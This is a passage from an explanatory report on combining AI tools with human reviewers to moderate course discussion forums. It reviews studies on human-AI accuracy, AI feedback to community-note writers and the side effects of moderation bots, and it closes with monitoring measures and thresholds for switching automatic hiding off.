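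*Human-AI Complementarity* reports one combination that was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. People and an AI fact-checked the same 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and majority votes of people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people were given search results and quotations without the AI's verdict.

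That closely resembles a well-designed review queue, but a course would probably gain less. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to report the result. They also combined several people's votes on each sentence, while a single person was right only 75.1% of the time on average. As people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and versions that showed more of the AI's opinion made them less accurate.

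Shi and colleagues had much less success with similar methods on their harder questions. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time. But across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, even the best rule for each one did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than using the people or Sonnet alone, whichever was better. A forum may therefore not benefit just because people and software make different mistakes, since it also needs a way to tell which is right about a particular post.

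*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports larger benefits when people work with AI interactively. Their scores rose by 16 to 24 percentage points, and they improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone. In a second set of data, the AI only gave advice, which is closer to what a moderation flag does, and teams gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong.

Feedback may help reviewers use that advice well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went. Compared with the better of people or AI alone, combinations averaged +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. When the AI explained its answers, the averages were +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without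 it. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, and the estimates are imprecise. But telling reviewers how their appeals and audited decisions turned out takes little effort, so a course needn't wait for stronger evidence.

### When AI argues with a human writer

AI can also help people write about a problem post instead of deciding whether to remove it. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write "community notes" that add context to misleading posts. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, asked 893 Americans to write notes like these about political posts. Each writer then revised their note after receiving GPT-4 feedback that supported its argument, opposed it or restated it. Another 1,354 Democrats and Republicans rated how helpful the notes were before and after revision.

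Writers used feedback less when it was a counterargument than when it was supportive or neutral. Among notes whose writers used the feedback, however, those that had received counterarguments were the most likely to improve. Telling writers that a human expert had written the feedback made no significant difference.

The evidence that counterarguments help more than supportive feedback is weaker than it may sound. Among Democratic raters, the estimated benefits of acting on counterarguments and acting on supportive feedback were almost identical (3.71 and 3.66 on the statistical scale used). The gap was clear only among Republican raters (3.82 and 2.24). The researchers assigned the type of feedback at random, but writers chose whether to act on it, and those who did may have been more careful. The raters also judged helpfulness rather than accuracy.

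The experiment didn't test notes written by AI alone. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite other work in which people rated AI-written notes as more helpful than human ones, so the combination might have produced better notes than people alone, but not better than AI alone. The closest equivalent in a course would be a model that challenges a reviewer's draft explanation before a student receives it. Staff could test this by asking people to rate the reviewer's draft, an explanation written by the model alone and the revised draft, without knowing which is which.

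### Effects that error rates miss

A forum could become less useful even if moderation removes the right posts. When the Facebook groups discussed earlier began requiring approval, the number of published posts fell by more than half. Course staff should track how many different students post each week, how many questions they ask and how many get an answer. Staff should also use a short survey to ask students whether they have decided against posting because they expected moderation.

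Comparing this term with the last provides only weak evidence, because the students and assignments may have changed. If a course has many discussion groups, staff could choose at random which groups hide flagged posts and which leave them up until review. With only ten groups, staff would detect a large drop in participation but probably miss a small one.

Moderation can also shift harassment to other communities. Nguyen, Rai and Maruping (2024), in *Understanding the Unintended Effects of Human-Machine Moderation in Addressing Harassment*, studied Reddit communities that added a bot to block people associated with harassment. They expected membership to fall and harassment to rise in neighbouring communities on the same topic, and they found evidence of both in 4 million comments. They also expected the communities' own members to harass outsiders more, but the paper's abstract doesn't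 report a result for this, so it would be wrong to cite the study as showing that the bot made members more abusive.

A course has little use for a blocklist bot, and enrolled students can't easily leave. But students whose insults disappear from the forum might continue them in a private WhatsApp group. Instructors shouldn't monitor those groups. They can ask in the survey whether disputes have moved there and make sure that anyone being harassed knows whom to tell.

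Other Reddit evidence is more favourable to bots. *Who, Why, and How* examines 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025 and reports that people were more likely to comply, and less likely to censor themselves, after moderation by a bot than by a human. The bots may not have caused this difference, because the study was observational and moderators may leave them the simplest violations, which are easy to correct. A course could use its own records to count how many students post again within two weeks of a removal.

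Course staff should measure delay as well as accuracy. When a community note appears on X, it takes 26 hours on average, and by then many people have seen the post. Staff should record how long violations stay visible and how long acceptable posts stay hidden. They should report the slowest tenth as well as the median, because long waits may not show up in an average, and they should report delays on evenings before deadlines separately. They should also record how many students saw each violation, much as Pinterest counts views.

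Workload includes appeals and auditing as well as reviewing flagged posts. In the invented course, 29 hours of review, five hours of appeals and about four hours of auditing add up to about 38 hours, not counting training or escalation. Results also depend on having enough staff. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing most exposure to hate speech would take roughly 1,000 moderators for German tweets and at least ten times as many for Arabic ones. A course that uses the same software as another but has half the reviewers is unlikely to get the same results.

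### What to monitor and when to stop

Small weekly counts vary a lot by chance. With 25 wrong removals in a twelve-week term, the average is about two a week, but there is roughly an even chance that some week will have five or more. Pinterest alerts staff only when a weekly change is large enough for its sample to detect reliably, and then rechecks the same posts before accepting the change as real. A course should do the same, except that one missed threat is enough to justify action.

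The limits below are starting points for a course like the invented one:

| Measure | How to collect it | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | An independent person rereads every removal each month | More than a third are wrong |
| Missed violations | A weighted audit of 500 unflagged posts, spread over the term | Any missed threat or plea for help, or several misses of the same kind |
| Wrong flags upheld | The 200-post comparison before term and after any change to the software | Reviewers uphold more than 10% |
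| Delay | Forum logs, checked weekly | Any homework question stays hidden past its deadline |
| Workload | Hours worked and flags left unread, checked weekly | The backlog grows for two weeks in a row |
| Participation | Students posting, questions answered and a mid-term survey | A clear fall compared with similar groups |

Staff should choose a response that fits the problem. If reviewers uphold too many wrong flags, staff can hide the scores from them and add a second reader. If the backlog grows, staff can raise the threshold for ordinary violations but still send safety alerts immediately. If one group of students gets most of the wrong flags, staff should stop acting on flags for that rule until they fix the problem.

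Staff should turn off automatic hiding the same day if the software hides a plea for help without alerting anyone, or if nobody is available to review hidden posts. They should also turn it off when a vendor changes the model, and keep it off until the new version passes the 200-post comparison. If, after one round of changes, reviewed flags for a rule still do worse than publishing everything, the course should stop using software for that rule and rely on student reports. Before term starts, the course should name someone who can make these decisions without waiting for a committee or the vendor.
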